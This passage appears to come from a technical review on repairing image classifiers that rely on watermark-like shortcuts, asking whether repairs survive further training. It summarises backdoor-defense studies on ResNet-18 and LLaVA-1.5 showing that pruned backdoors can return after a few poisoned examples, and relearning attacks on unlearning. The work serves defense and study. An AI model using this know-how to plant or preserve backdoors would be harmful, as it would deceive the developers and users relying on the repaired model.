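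*Peel, Don't Whack* also tested the idea on a ResNet-18 that separated cats from dogs, with a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating as cues. The classifier became less accurate on some groups, as the theory predicts, but worst-group accuracy did not fall as training covered more cues. These cues resemble watermarks and acquisition artifacts more than a street scene does. Someone repairing a classifier with several artifacts should therefore check each combination of cues, because accuracy can fall for other groups even when it improves for the worst one.

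### Further training with the artifact present

A repair may not last if a developer later fine-tunes the classifier on new photographs and some contain the old watermark. The closest tests come from research on backdoors. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired networks that had planted triggers, then fine-tuned them for five passes on 1,000 images. Most of these were ordinary, and the number with the trigger was less than 1% of the number used in the original attack, or fewer than 25 for a typical attack on CIFAR-10.

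The backdoors returned quickly. The attack success rate rose back to about 82% on average in networks repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which deletes units sensitive to small weight changes, and to about 85% in networks repaired with a method based on fine-tuning. The rate stayed low in networks that had never contained a backdoor and were given the same training, so the repaired networks must have retained something that made relearning easier.

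The gradient that explained why fine-tuning on clean images can fail, $(\partial L/\partial z_j)\,a_k$, also explains this quick return after pruning. Suppose a developer sets the weight from unit $k$ to unit $j$ to zero. This removes only the connection, so unit $k$ still has an activation of 8 on watermarked images, and training doesn't have to relearn the detector. If $\partial L/\partial z_j$ is −0.5 and the step size is 0.01, one training step on a watermarked image raises the weight from 0 to 0.04. The next watermarked image then adds $0.04 \times 8 = 0.32$ to the input of unit $j$.

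So the two ways of ablating a unit can behave differently in later training, even though they give identical predictions. If the code holds the unit's output $a_k$ at zero, the training loss does not update the unit's outgoing weights, and the detector stays disconnected. Other units can still learn to detect the watermark.

The same pattern appears in a system that combines an image encoder with a language model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) repaired LLaVA-1.5 and then trained it further on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After Fine-Pruning, which deletes units with low activation and then fine-tunes, as few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned substantially more slowly when the repair had removed whole directions from the weights.

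Min and colleagues found one repair that lasted much better, which was to fine-tune the network on images with the exact trigger and their correct labels. In one set of tests on a ResNet-18, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.1% to 1.3%, and the rate was only 2.2% after the later training. A developer who has found a watermark can likewise train the classifier on correctly labelled watermarked images. This is a strong alternative to a direct edit, especially if the classifier will be trained again.

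To investigate the difference, they mixed the original and repaired weights using Brown and colleagues' formula. For most repairs, the success rate tended to rise above 20% once the original weights made up more than half of the mixture. After training with the exact trigger, the rate stayed low until the original weights made up more than 80%. Mixing in more of the original weights to regain robustness could therefore also bring a weak repair closer to failure.

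When the trigger is unknown, Path-Aware Minimization starts from a reconstructed one. At each training step, it computes the gradient a short distance back towards the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to the current weights. In the ResNet-18 tests, the backdoor's success rate was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after the later training. The method changes the whole network and lowered clean accuracy by about two points, so it lacks much of the appeal of a small edit.

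Backdoors may exaggerate how easily a natural artifact would return, since three of the four attacks used false labels and all of them planted very reliable cues. But new data could contain far more than 25 watermarked images. If nearly half of the new carton photographs had a watermark, as in ImageNet, even a network that had never learned the shortcut would probably learn it. No edit to the old weights can prevent that, so the developer also has to clean the new data or repeat the repair.

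### Further training without the artifact

Removing watermarks from the new data may not preserve the repair if the deleted unit also detected something useful. Training on unmarked images should not restore the outgoing weights of a unit that detects only watermarks. But if the unit also responds to window bars, and these help with classification, training could restore its weights, and watermarks would then affect the output again.

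Nobody seems to have tested whether the repair of an artifact shortcut survives a change in the data. The nearest evidence concerns unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget selected data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on harmless data outside the forgotten set can bring forgotten content back. Its subtitle attributes the failures to syntax, which has no direct equivalent in a photograph, so the study is only an analogy for watermarks.

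*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that some methods for making an image classifier forget a class move the boundaries between classes but leave the forgotten class separate from the others in the final activations. Updating only the last layer, using artificial activation vectors instead of any original images, sometimes restored such a class. Accuracy on the other classes stayed nearly the same.

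*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that relearning attacks based on ordinary fine-tuning had recovered little accuracy on forgotten image classes. A more direct method worked better, using a few images of the forgotten class to find a typical activation vector and then blending that vector into the class's weights in the last layer. A weak result from ordinary fine-tuning therefore does not prove that the information is gone.

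Repairs to the last layer seem especially vulnerable to this problem, because the earlier layers still respond to the artifact exactly as before. These repairs are also lost if someone replaces the last layer to reuse the network.

An earlier edit can leave traces too, as Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, show. They compare an image with a copy from which they have removed one cue. At each layer, they take the activations at the cue's location from the copy and put them into the original, then measure how much of the cue's effect disappears:

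$$W_l = \frac{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{activations replaced at layer } l)}{z(\text{original}) - z(\text{copy without the cue})} .$$

Here $z$ is the score for the class that the network originally predicted. For example, that score might be 10 with the cue and 4 without it. If replacing activations in an early layer lowers the score from 10 to 4.5, then $W_l = 5.5/6$, or about 0.92. If the same replacement in a late layer lowers it only to 9, $W_l$ is about 0.17, because by that layer most of the cue's influence no longer depends on where the cue appeared.

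Wang and Lu found this pattern across several datasets and types of network. The cue's effect on the activations first spread to other locations, and replacing the activations at the original location stopped working only later. They warn that a correction at a fixed late layer may change the final scores without removing the dependence on the cue that has already built up. Their alternative chooses a layer for each image and reconstructs the activations there, but it requires the cue's location and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

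Their tests used backgrounds and accompanying objects, so a small watermark might spread differently. The finding may still help explain why rewriting worked better when Santurkar and colleagues matched the whole image instead of only the altered part. It also gives a developer a reason to edit a layer before the cue has spread, although that layer has to be late enough to recognise the cue.

The most encouraging result for pruning comes from real watermarks. Bykov and colleagues warn that networks fine-tuned from an ImageNet classifier can inherit its sensitivity to Chinese characters. When they left out the most watermark-sensitive activations before fine-tuning, the new networks relied less on watermarks, without a significant loss of accuracy. The effect of pruning can therefore last through fine-tuning, at least when relearning the watermark wouldn't improve performance on the new training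 data.
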